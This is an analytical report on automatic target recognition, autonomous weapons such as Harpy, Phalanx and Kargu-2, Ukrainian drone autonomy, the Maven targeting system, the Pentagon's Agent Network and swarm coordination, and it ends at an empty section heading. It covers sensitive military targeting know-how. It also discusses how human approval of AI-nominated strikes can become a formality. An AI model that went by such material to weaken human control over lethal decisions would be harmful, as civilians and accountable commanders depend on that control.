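Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that classifies objects in sensor data. It dates from the 1970s, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found that it still worked on the same principle in 2017. The software holds a library of signatures, which are measurable traits of certain types of target. It compares each object with the library, reports a type if the match is close enough, and otherwise ignores the object. A signature may be a tank's shape and height, a missile's speed or radio emissions, or the noise a submarine makes. A weapon that uses ATR cannot learn new signatures after launch.

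This method works well for large, distinctive objects against a plain background. In bad weather or cluttered surroundings, it produces many more false detections.

Clutter makes a recognition program's alarms less reliable, partly because it adds more objects that the program can mistake for targets. Suppose that a program recognises 90 per cent of tanks and mistakes 2 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. In a desert with ten tanks and ten other vehicles, it will flag nine tanks and usually nothing else. On a road with ten tanks and 990 other vehicles, the same error rates will lead it to flag nine tanks and about 20 other vehicles, so about two out of three alarms will be false. On a real road, it would probably also make more mistakes per vehicle, because vehicles partly hide one another.

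Newer programs learn from large numbers of labelled images, adjusting their internal settings until their answers match the labels. Engineers don't have to describe what a lorry looks like from behind, and the program can learn to cope with odd angles and partial views. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found this approach used only in experiments, because suitable images were scarce and often secret, and because nobody could predict how a learned program would react to a scene unlike those in its training.

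The war in Ukraine has eased the shortage of images. A weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes told the BBC that the software of the Hornet, an American-made attack drone, had learned from thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* describes another program that tells cars, lorries and motorcycles apart. Recognition now works at up to two kilometres, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*.

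More footage has not stopped the software from making mistakes in cluttered scenes. A developer quoted in CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* says that trees confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so operators have to double-check what it has locked on to. Russian crews have begun painting white stripes and swirls on their lorries, apparently to confuse the drones, but it is unclear whether this works. None of these accounts includes an error rate, so they can't be used to estimate how many false alarms to expect on a busy road.

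### Recognising a tank and judging a person

Software can label a tank correctly without settling whether anyone may attack it. International humanitarian law, as Anews summarises it, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. The lawful decision would differ between a tank in an open field and one next to a full school, or between a crew loading a shell and a crew climbing out with their hands up.

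The judgement is harder still when the potential target is a person. Soldiers usually wear uniforms, but the law protects those who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and they may look much like soldiers taking cover. A civilian may carry a rifle to guard a farm. The judgement depends on what people are doing and why, which an image often doesn't show. In 2017, image software could recognise that someone was running but not why, and Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of no deployed system that could pick out suspicious behaviour on a battlefield. Weighing harm to civilians against military advantage also requires knowing the purpose of the attack, which a camera can't record.

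Existing weapons separate targets from other objects only by ignoring whatever doesn't match a signature. The survey found that sentry guns were the only weapons using ATR against people, and that they could only identify a target as human. One of them, Samsung's now-retired SGR-A1, could reportedly recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender, but a person may stop fighting in many other ways.

Ukrainian drones can now lock on to people as well as vehicles and continue the attack under jamming, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*. A lock only keeps the drone pointed at the same person, so someone still has to decide beforehand that this person is a lawful target. The Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the software compares camera images with stored examples but does not "understand"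 a situation as an operator does.

### Five families of weapon

Boulanin and Verbruggen describe five types of weapon in which machines perform several or all of these steps. The table gives one example of each.

| Family | Example | What the machine looks for | Who selects the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence | Phalanx, a US naval gun | Fast objects on course for the ship | The machine, while a crew supervises |
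| Active protection of vehicles | Trophy, Israel | Rockets and missiles approaching the vehicle | The machine |
| Sentry guns | Super aEgis II, South Korea | Human heat and movement | An operator, in the mode that buyers reportedly use |
| Guided munitions | Dual-Mode Brimstone, UK | Radar images that resemble armoured vehicles | The missile, in an area set by its crew, unless someone guides it by laser |
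| Loitering munitions | Harpy, Israel | Radar emissions | The munition, in an area set before launch |

Four of the five examples can select a target by themselves in ordinary use, and three of those four look for speed, direction or a radio signal. Only the Brimstone has to tell one kind of vehicle from another.

### Air defence and its modes

At least 89 countries had automatic air defences in 2017, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. That is nearly three times the number Scharre and Horowitz gave two years earlier for defensive weapons that fire on their own under human supervision. The later count is probably higher because it uses a broader definition, not because many more countries bought such systems.

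The Phalanx is a ship's last defence against missiles. Its radar detects an object, and its computer checks whether the object is coming closer, whether it will hit the ship if it stays on its path, and whether its speed falls within a set range. The computer treats any object that passes all three checks as a target. It does this without establishing that the object is a missile, because very little else flies at a warship in this way.

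Larger air defence systems cover wide areas where airliners and friendly aircraft also fly, so they need more information. Operators enter flight paths, which the systems use to work out zones where they can fire safely. Many systems also send a coded radio query called identification friend or foe. A correct reply identifies an aircraft as friendly, but silence does not prove that it is hostile, since it may be civilian or have broken equipment. Patriot batteries have shot down friendly aircraft despite these safeguards.

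Air defences can run in three broad modes:

- In manual mode, the radar displays objects, and the crew classifies them, selects targets and fires.
- In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies and ranks the threats and prepares the shot, then waits for the crew's consent.
- In automatic mode, the computer fires at whatever meets its rules, while the crew watches and can stop it.

Switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode transfers authority from people to the machine but does not make the machine more intelligent. Both modes may use the same radar and the same rules.

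Boulanin and Verbruggen concentrate on the semi-automatic and automatic modes. They found too little public information to compare the rules that different forces follow. They assume that guns such as the Phalanx normally run in automatic mode, because these guns fire at the last moment. For the Patriot, the choice of mode depends on the type of threat and how soon it will arrive. A crew may have time to approve a shot at a distant aircraft but not at each missile in a salvo. The Aegis coordinates a warship's radars and weapons and can attack as well as defend. Its full automatic mode is reserved for protecting the ship against cruise missiles.

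Prioritisation in these systems can be more sophisticated than the word "automatic" implies. Israel's Iron Dome, for example, calculates where an incoming rocket will land and may suggest letting it fall to save an interceptor if it threatens nothing of value.

People can also misidentify an aircraft that a machine has detected and tracked correctly. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. The ship's Aegis system had reportedly detected that the aircraft was climbing and sending signals on a civilian frequency. Under stress, the officers believed that it was a combat aircraft descending to attack. Any proposal to leave identification to people has to account for this case, although a machine that fired at every unidentified aircraft might have done no better.

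### Vehicle protection and sentry guns

Active protection systems defend tanks and other vehicles against rockets and missiles. They work like a smaller Phalanx and assess objects by speed and path. All 17 models in the 2017 survey could handle everything from detection to firing on their own, because there is no time for a person to approve a shot. Rheinmetall's version reacts in less than a thousandth of a second. The crew inside the vehicle can shut the system down, but this only prevents later shots.

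Active protection systems target rockets, but many can endanger people nearby because they stop the rocket with an explosion close to the vehicle. The US military worried about this risk to soldiers and civilians, and by 2017 it had not fielded any such system. Israel's use of Trophy in Gaza in 2014 reportedly caused no civilian casualties, but Boulanin and Verbruggen point out that these systems had seen little combat. The crew has to judge in advance who might be standing near the vehicle, since the system makes only a simple decision about the incoming object.

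Sentry guns target people. The South Korean Super aEgis II can detect a person three kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night, according to its manufacturer. It reacts mainly to heat and movement. It can reportedly detect explosives under someone's clothes, but in 2017 it could not tell a soldier from a civilian.

The company, DODAAM, originally built the gun to do everything by itself, including warning the person through a loudspeaker. Prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added modes in which an operator supervises the gun or has to enter a password and fire it manually. According to the company, all its customers chose the manual mode, which reduces the gun's authority but leaves its sensors unchanged.

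Lawyers disagree over whether anyone could lawfully let such a gun fire by itself. Critics argue that this is always unlawful if the weapon cannot recognise civilians or judge proportionality. Others argue that a commander could lawfully use it where civilians are unlikely to be present and force would be proportionate, such as in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. On this view, a person, not the gun, makes the legal judgement beforehand for a particular place and period. The argument is reasonable as long as the place stays as the commander judged it to be, and it is about as strong as it can be for a fixed gun on a closed border.

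### Missiles that search an area

Most guided munitions attack a target or a location that people have already chosen. The Dual-Mode Brimstone is an exception. Its crew assigns it an area and checks for friendly forces, civilians and civilian objects there. The missile then searches the area for radar images that match an armoured vehicle, and it can reportedly reject buses, cars and buildings. Missiles fired together can divide the targets among themselves. The Brimstone has no mode that requires human approval in flight, although someone can guide it with a laser.

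Norway's Naval Strike Missile recognises ships by comparing heat images with a library that its operators build from photographs. Its manufacturer, Kongsberg, puts the chance of accidentally attacking a civilian ship at close to zero. But Kongsberg sells the missile, and Boulanin and Verbruggen report its claim without test results. Still, this method is far better suited to finding ships than to finding a lorry in a village, because ships are large and the sea is a plain background.

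### Harpy and Altius

Harpy is an old and simple weapon that selects its own targets. Israel developed it after the 1982 war in Lebanon, where it had destroyed air defences with a combination of decoy drones and missiles that home in on radars. The munition flies to an area set before launch, then switches on a receiver to search for radar signals. If it finds several radars, it can rank them by rules its users have programmed. Then it dives into the one it has selected.

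A munition that homes in on radar needs no elaborate target recognition, because the signal from an operating radar reveals both the type of object and its location, and few civilian objects emit anything similar. Harpy has worked this way since the early 1990s, according to Just Security. The signal doesn't show who lives next to the radar, however, so the people who launch the munition have to find that out.

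Israel's later models can do more, but their users have given them less autonomy. The Harop and a newer version of Harpy have cameras as well as radar receivers, and both have a mode that keeps a person in the loop. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that operators seemed to reserve the fully autonomous mode for attacks on air defences and preferred human control against targets such as armoured vehicles. Azerbaijan reportedly kept a person in the loop when it used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016. The targets included artillery, air defences and a bus full of volunteers, and a radar receiver could not have found the bus.

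Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate their attacks through the company's Lattice software, but according to the chief executive's 2023 account, an operator decides whether each attack goes ahead. Harpy is much less sophisticated but has full authority over target selection, while Altius reportedly has none.

Part of this difference comes from caution about errors, because software that identifies vehicles by their appearance can make mistakes that a radar receiver cannot. Institutional reluctance is another reason. The United States, Britain and Germany all began developing loitering munitions that would attack by themselves, then cancelled them, partly because of cost and technical trouble. The US Air Force was also reportedly unwilling to own a weapon it could not control at all times.

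Manufacturers' descriptions are a poor guide to how autonomous a weapon is. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021), written for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, warns that some companies advertise autonomy as a sign of innovation while others stress human decisions to avoid controversy. The maker of the Mini Harpy has done both, promising that a person watching the video can stop an attack up to the last moment while also offering a "fully autonomous" option. The buyer's choice of mode then determines whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

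### Libya, the V2U and Operation Spiderweb

The Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, is often cited as the first weapon to hunt people by itself. Just Security traces the claim to a 2021 United Nations report on the civil war in Libya, which described government forces using the drone, without a data connection to an operator, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

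There is much stronger evidence that the drone was in Libya than of how it selected its targets. A missing data link does not show that the drone chose a target itself, because an operator may have chosen it before the link ended. Proving how the target was chosen would require a record of what the operator saw and when the drone began its attack, and nobody has made such a record public.

The evidence on Russia's V2U is stronger, but it comes largely from Ukraine, Russia's opponent in the war. Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia deployed the drone in February 2025 and that its sensors and software let it work where radio control is impossible. Its onboard computer can plausibly select targets, and opponents can examine wreckage for evidence of that capability, but it is harder to learn from wreckage whether Russian crews actually let the computer select them.

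A more serious claim followed in Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), which relays a New York Times report that an AI-guided drone killed three people in July 2026. Experts believed that these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. The drone contained a small Nvidia computer for onboard processing, but this doesn't establish who picked the target, because the same computer could steer a drone towards something an operator had marked. If the experts are right, the incident largely settles the dispute over whether Russia uses such weapons, though one incident is little evidence of how often it does.

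Accounts of Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields, disagree about how much the software did. Ukraine hid the drones in lorries and claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. According to Just Security, drones that lost their signal picked out and ranked the aircraft. In Ukraine's own account, reported in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, the drones continued along a planned route, and their warheads activated when they detected a target. Ranking aircraft takes considerably more image analysis than detecting that one is below.

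In either version, people had chosen the airfields and the kind of target beforehand. Large aircraft parked in the open are close to ideal targets for recognition software. The operation is good evidence that drones can finish an attack after losing contact, but only weak evidence that they could find targets in a busier place.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes software packages for perception, recognition and navigation that manufacturers can install on different drones. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study, told GZERO Media in 2025 that autonomy in Ukraine was "very partial" and consisted of separate functions.

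The most widespread of these functions is terminal guidance, which covers the last several hundred metres of an attack. UNIAN, citing Business Insider's August 2026 interview with a former drone operator, Dmytro Zhluktenko, describes how it usually works:

1. The operator finds a target on the video and selects it.
2. The operator marks it for the drone's camera and guidance software.
3. The software follows the marked object and corrects the drone's course.
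4. If the link breaks, because of jamming or a steep dive, the drone continues towards the same object.

Here the machine only tracks and steers. It may use AI or a much simpler program, and it never has to identify the object.

This modest function appears to have had a large effect. The Decoder reports CSIS's finding that it raised the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so that one or two drones could often achieve what had taken eight or nine. The two claims are consistent, since a hit rate of 12 per cent means about eight drones per hit and one of 75 per cent means fewer than two. But they come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not from a controlled trial, and manufacturers have products to sell. A hit also means only that the drone reached the object the operator had marked, which may have been the wrong one.

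By 2026, some drones could also look for targets. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) cites Ukraine's Defence Ministry as saying that AI helps medium-range drones identify targets in the final phase of flight. The Janes expert quoted by Teslova describes Ukraine launching hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away and using AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them". If nobody approved those attacks, the Hornet would be finding and attacking lorries on its own, as Harpy does with radars.

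An officer of Ukraine's Azov corps, which flies modified Hornets, described the process more precisely in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. Commanders assign each unit a section of road, and intelligence staff specify which types of vehicle matter most. The drones then search for targets. He said the software can recognise and attack a vehicle without an operator, but the unit's policy is that only the operator decides. He also said a person "usually" takes the final decision, which leaves room for exceptions he did not describe.

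His account seems to conflict with a statement about Perennial Autonomy, which makes the Hornet. Rozouvan, in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*, quotes a source close to the company who said that it does not support fully autonomous selection or engagement. On its smaller Bumblebee drone, the software proposes targets and the operator chooses among them. The officer may have been describing software on other drones, or the source may have been describing what the company endorses rather than what its products can do. Ukrainian units also modify their Hornets, but the officer mentioned changes only to the engines and communications.

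Kyiv's official position is that people decide on every strike. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Ukraine even prohibits AI during the final stage of an interception, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's description unless the ban covers only the decision to attack. The journal also reports a claim by the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that drones in a test had full authority to select and kill targets. Ukraine has not confirmed this, though a government has reasons to stay silent. The claim is weak evidence by itself because a developer has reasons to exaggerate.

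Long-range drones are often less autonomous than reports about them suggest. Janes cites a September 2026 report by the state news agency Tass in which a Russian security source said that most Ukrainian drones attacking targets inside Russia fly pre-programmed routes and that operators still control some of those sent against the most valuable targets. A drone that flies a pre-programmed route to a refinery navigates autonomously, but a person chose the target beforehand.

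Together, these accounts make it likely that some drones in regular use can select targets, but they do not establish that Ukraine routinely lets them do so. Often a unit's rule forbids it, and outsiders have almost no way to check whether the unit follows that rule.

### When the tanks scatter

The American category of "specific target group" becomes unclear when the group breaks up. Just Security describes a tank formation that scatters before a swarm of drones arrives. In the 20 minutes between the sighting and the swarm's arrival, each tank could travel up to five kilometres across country at 15 kilometres an hour, so it could be anywhere in a circle of almost 80 square kilometres.

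The attack still falls within the definition if another drone has followed every tank the whole time and the swarm receives their new positions, because each tank remains one that a person selected. The attack also falls within the definition if an operator looks at fresh images and selects the tanks again one by one.

The difficult case is when the swarm has lost sight of the tanks and searches the circle for them. Recognition software can classify an object as a tank, but it cannot determine whether the tank belongs to that formation. The circle may also contain tanks from another enemy unit, or a captured one that friendly troops are driving. In practice, the order to attack the formation has become an order to attack any tank in the area, and the directive's examples exclude general classes of target. On that reading, the swarm is selecting targets itself and has become an autonomous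 weapon in mid-flight, with no change to its software.

If reconnaissance had found no other tanks for miles, a commander could reasonably conclude five minutes after the sighting that every tank in the circle belonged to the formation. After two hours, that conclusion would be much less reliable. Even if the swarm found exactly the right tanks, the risk to civilians might have changed, because the person who approved the attack judged that risk for an open road and the tanks may now be hiding between farmhouses.

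The Ukrainian road hunts would fail the test more clearly. "Fuel tankers on this section of road" describes a type of vehicle within an area, and nobody has seen the specific tankers when the drones take off. Under the American definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous only if an operator selects each tanker after the drone finds it.

Just Security calls on the Pentagon to state how tightly bounded a target group must be. It also notes that it is unclear how the commander who approved the original attack would be held responsible if the swarm broke the law. An expiry time for the approval, a search boundary and a cap on the number of tanks would each help, but none would let the software distinguish between tanks of the same model.

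## Intelligence analysis, planning and groups of machines

Before a swarm can chase a tank formation, someone has to find the formation in a mass of sensor data, decide that it matters and send the drones. Software increasingly does part of this work. It affects which targets people consider, which weapons they use and how quickly they decide, although it doesn't release weapons itself.

### Sorting, nominating, planning and assigning

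Militaries collect far more images than people can look at. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to have software do the first review of drone video. The project's best-known product, the Maven Smart System, now puts drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

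This kind of sorting labels objects, and people decide which ones matter. Software that nominates goes further and proposes a particular object or person as a target. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats the two as separate uses with separate problems. A program may label 40 lorries correctly and still nominate the wrong one. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, describe software that can nominate people whose habits resemble those of other suspects. This resemblance is much weaker evidence than a radar's signal, because a suspect's relatives or taxi driver may share many of his movements.

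Software can also propose a plan, such as which aircraft should attack and with what weapon, and assign tasks to particular units or machines.

A program can influence a decision without recommending anything. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that merges sensor data into one picture for commanders. Hepworth and colleagues concede that any information a person reads may have the same effect. The software differs mainly in scale, because one program can determine what an entire staff sees.

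### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Blanchard and Bruun compare autonomous weapons with decision support systems, which analyse data and recommend actions but don't carry them out. They divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. An autonomous weapon works only in the third phase, where it carries out a decision that people made in general terms beforehand. Decision support systems can help people make decisions in every phase, although Blanchard and Bruun think their use in setting goals is still mostly an aspiration.

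| | Autonomous weapon system | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Judges the likely effects before activating it | Interprets each output and decides whether to act on it |
| How an error causes harm | Directly, unless something stops the attack | Only if a person accepts the output and acts on it |
| Main safeguards | Limits on target type, area and duration, and a way to stop it | The user's ability to challenge, correct or disregard outputs |

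The same equipment can serve as decision support or as an autonomous weapon, as a Patriot battery does when its crew switches from manual to automatic mode. Blanchard and Bruun therefore recommend looking at how people use a system, the surroundings they use it in, its connection to weapons, and the rules on who may authorise an attack. They warn that decision support becomes an autonomous weapon in practice if the operator passively approves whatever it recommends.

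Intelligence software can now connect almost directly to weapons. Palantir, the American company that builds Maven's main software, told Janes that parts of its platform can link a sensor to a weapon automatically once a person approves the target. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* gives an example in which the software sends a message to an aircraft's fire control computer and the pilot only has to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. Here, both the person who approves the target and the pilot still make a decision. If the missile were on an uncrewed launcher, the approval could be the last human decision before impact. Palantir says each military can choose how much to automate, within the law.

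### One nomination, from image to approval

Maven's details are partly secret, but CSIS, Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, and the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describe enough of it to follow one target, such as a mobile missile launcher:

1. A satellite photographs an area, and image software labels an object as a launcher.
2. The label appears on the map that the whole staff shares, so the artillery intelligence officer and the image analysts see it at once.
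3. An analyst compares it with other data, such as radar images or intercepted signals, and confirms or rejects the label.
4. The staff check that the launcher is a lawful target and decide how urgent it is.
5. The software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, by criteria such as time to strike, distance and fuel.
6. The request goes up the chain of command, and a commander approves or refuses it.
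7. A unit fires, and analysts use new images to assess the damage.

Software performs most of the first and fifth steps, and people make the decisions in the others. But by the time the request reaches the commander, several earlier choices have narrowed the request to one launcher and a few ways of striking it. The formal US procedure follows the same order. In a guide for students, the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the commander's decision in the fourth phase, after setting objectives, developing and ranking targets, and analyzing the available capabilities.

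The commander may also see less than the analyst did. *Target Workbench* (2023), Palantir's product sheet for its targeting software, describes a process in which targets pass through stages such as "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval", and users see only the stages they have permission to see. This protects secrets, but an analyst's doubts could fail to reach the commander unless someone attaches them to the approval request.

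### How approval becomes a formality

Suppose sensors pick up 5,000 objects and the software shows ten of them to a commander, who studies each one and rejects three. The commander has approved every strike and used real judgement, but only on those ten objects. The commander could catch the software's false alarms but not its misses, and could not notice that a more important target was ranked eleventh. If the software also ranks the available weapons by time to strike, a commander who habitually takes the first option is choosing by speed without having decided to.

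Approval means even less when operators have no time to study the ten. Probasco reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises to match the performance of the best targeting cell of the Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared the work equally, they would have 72 seconds per decision if each needed one person, or 24 seconds if each needed three.

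The figures from the 2026 war with Iran are larger but harder to interpret. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Stanley is the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, so he was describing his own office's work. He did not specify which steps take seconds, and staff may have prepared many of the targets long before the war, so his figures don't show that anyone approved a strike within seconds.

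CSIS believes that Maven can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous, but its evidence measures speed and staffing, not how often the targets were correct. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

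Blanchard and Bruun discuss a similar problem with Habsora, a system that reportedly recommends targets to the Israeli military in Gaza. A person formally authorises each strike, but the procedure reportedly does little to slow the step from recommendation to attack. Speed can also harm civilians even when every recommendation is reasonable, because an attack may come before anyone learns that civilians are present. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes both problems worse.

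### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

According to Bloomberg's account on NDTV, the revised US targeting doctrine has a new chapter on the future of targeting, which describes a shift from people initiating actions to AI initiating them under human monitoring. The Pentagon writes in the chapter that the speed of war and US adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This forecast does not authorise any particular system, but it shows planners and buyers what to prepare for.

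The risk of letting AI initiate actions depends on what counts as an action. If AI initiates a search by turning a drone's camera towards a road, a mistake wastes a few minutes. If it initiates a strike, people monitoring it can only veto the strike, and they must notice the mistake in time. It is unclear from Bloomberg's quotations which of these the Pentagon means. Outsiders cannot check, because the latest public edition is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018).

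The Pentagon official who told Bloomberg that a human stays in the loop for critical decisions also said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. According to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth similarly told senators that "humans make decisions". These assurances are compatible with the doctrine for now, because they describe the present and the doctrine's new chapter describes the future. They would remain compatible if AI initiated only searches and analysis. If AI initiated strikes under human monitoring, people would be on the loop, and the Pentagon would have to give up either its assurance that a human stays in the loop or the usual meaning of that phrase.

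The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, holds commanders responsible whatever tool they use, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. Lyngaas points out that existing law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI.

The revision expanded the guidance on protecting civilians. It came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a US strike on a school next to a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. Bloomberg gives an estimate of 120 children killed, while Iranian state media reported at least 168. Some Democrats in Congress have asked whether AI contributed to the strike, but neither Bloomberg nor Lyngaas reports evidence that it did. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could prevent some errors.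 For instance, software could compare each proposed target with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Such a check would give people a reason to stop, unlike most of the tools described so far, which help them proceed faster.

### A network of AI agents

On 25 June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a project for battle management and targeting. An AI agent is a program that takes a series of steps towards a goal without waiting for a person to request each one. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, supply the underlying technology.

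The department insists that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", but its intended role is broad. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) describes it as extending "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, adds that human-supervised agents will support "predictive targeting". Much of this was still a plan at the time of the announcement. CDAO scheduled the first targeting agents for within the project's first year, and the department promised rigorous testing but gave no results.

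An agent that scans continuously interrupts a commander on its own initiative when it determines that a development is important enough. In Maven, as CSIS describes it, image software also labels objects unprompted, but a person then selects one and works through the options. An agent could report a target and present the options at the same time. People would still approve the strike, but more of the steps before it would happen without them.

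Chains of agents also make errors harder to trace. Suppose one agent reports a "possible launcher", a second summarises this as "launcher", and a third plans a strike on it. The uncertainty has disappeared before anyone sees the plan, even though each agent did roughly what its designers intended. A commander can catch the error only by checking the original image and its label as well as the plan.

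### How groups of machines coordinate

Assigning tasks becomes more complicated when the recipients are machines that can pass tasks among themselves. Designers have four basic methods, which they can combine:

- With *central tasking*, one computer or operator gives every machine its task. The result is easy to inspect, but the group depends on its links to the centre.
- With *a leader*, one machine directs the others and speaks for them to the operator. Fewer long-range messages are necessary, but the group needs a rule for replacing a lost leader.
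- In *an auction*, the machines bid for each task according to, for example, their distance from it, and the best bid wins. The group can share out new work without a centre, as long as its members can communicate.
- With *local rules*, each machine reacts only to its neighbours, for instance by keeping its distance and matching their direction, much as starlings do in a flock. This can work with very large groups, but no machine holds a plan for the whole.

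An auction can produce a poor plan even if every machine bids correctly. Suppose two drones must photograph two bridges. Drone A is 2 kilometres from the north bridge and 3 from the south bridge, while drone B is 4 kilometres from the north bridge and 9 from the south. If the north bridge comes up first, A wins it with a bid of 2, and B has to fly 9 kilometres to the south bridge. The total is 11 kilometres. Sending A to the south bridge and B to the north bridge would have taken only 7, but neither drone compared the two plans.

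### Behaviour that no single machine's settings show

The interaction in the bridge example wastes a little battery power, but the same kind of interaction can also produce group behaviour that nobody chose. For example, 20 drones might be searching for vehicles under one extra rule, which is that when a neighbour reports a vehicle, a drone flies over, checks it and reports what it sees. One drone mistakes a glinting puddle for a lorry. Two neighbours come to check, make the same mistake because they run the same software, and report a lorry as well. Their reports attract more neighbours, and soon most of the group is circling the puddle and leaving the rest of the area unsearched, although no drone has a setting that tells it to abandon the search.

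The operator sees a lorry that many drones have confirmed. If each drone independently had a 2 per cent chance of making this mistake, three drones would all make it about once in 125,000 cases. But if they all run the same software and see the puddle from a similar angle, the chance that all three are wrong may stay close to 2 per cent. Extra confirmations add little evidence unless the drones use different sensors or software.

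A limit on each machine does not impose the same limit on the group. A rule that each drone may attack only once still allows ten drones to attack the same building ten times if they can't tell each other what they have done. A designer who wants no more than one attack per building has to set that limit for the whole group and make sure it holds when messages are lost. Testers have to fly the drones together, because tests of one drone cannot reveal problems that arise only in a group.

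### Swarms and mass launches

In a swarm, the machines exchange information and change what they do in response, so a large number of drones in the same area is not necessarily a swarm. The hundreds of Hornets that Ukraine reportedly launches towards one area may each be searching for targets independently, and the number of drones in Operation Spiderweb is no evidence that they coordinated.

A convincing demonstration would remove a machine mid-mission and show the others taking over its work without an operator's help. It would also show what happens when the machines lose contact with one another. A light show with hundreds of drones would fail the first test if every drone flew a path calculated beforehand.

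American claims about swarms mostly concern development. In his May 2026 statement to Congress, Stanley described Swarm Forge, another Pentagon project, as a "semi-autonomous swarm development program" undergoing tests. CDAO reports that Swarm Forge took new drone capabilities from development to use in the field, with trained operators, within 90 days. It does not state whether those drones coordinated with one another, so the report is evidence of fast procurement but not of a working swarm.

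### Taking back control of recommendations

An operator who disagrees with a decision support system can simply refuse its recommendation, because nothing happens until a person acts. Blanchard and Bruun ask whether users can challenge, correct or disregard an output. To disregard a nomination, the operator needs only the authority and time to say no. To challenge it, the operator needs the evidence behind it, such as the original image. To correct it, the operator has to change the shared record, or the false label will stay on everyone else's map and may later lead to a new nomination.

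Some errors require correcting the software. Soldiers using Maven noticed that a recognition program performed worse as the weather changed, and Probasco reports that they worked with the developers to improve it. They could do so because they were still comparing the program's labels with what they saw.

A unit that no longer trusts the software can in principle return to manual procedures, but staffing makes this difficult. If manual work really takes 2,000 people to achieve what 20 achieve with Maven, then 20 people working by hand would produce about 1 per cent as much. This comparison is rough because it sets a wartime cell against an exercise, but even a tenth of that gap would force a commander to accept far fewer strikes or keep using software the unit distrusts. Returning to manual work is realistic only if the unit keeps enough trained people and practises without the software.

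Removing a single component can also take months. Maven has used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to interpret data and answer analysts' questions. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms restricting Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that he could not easily activate other models, because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work.

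### Taking back control of a group

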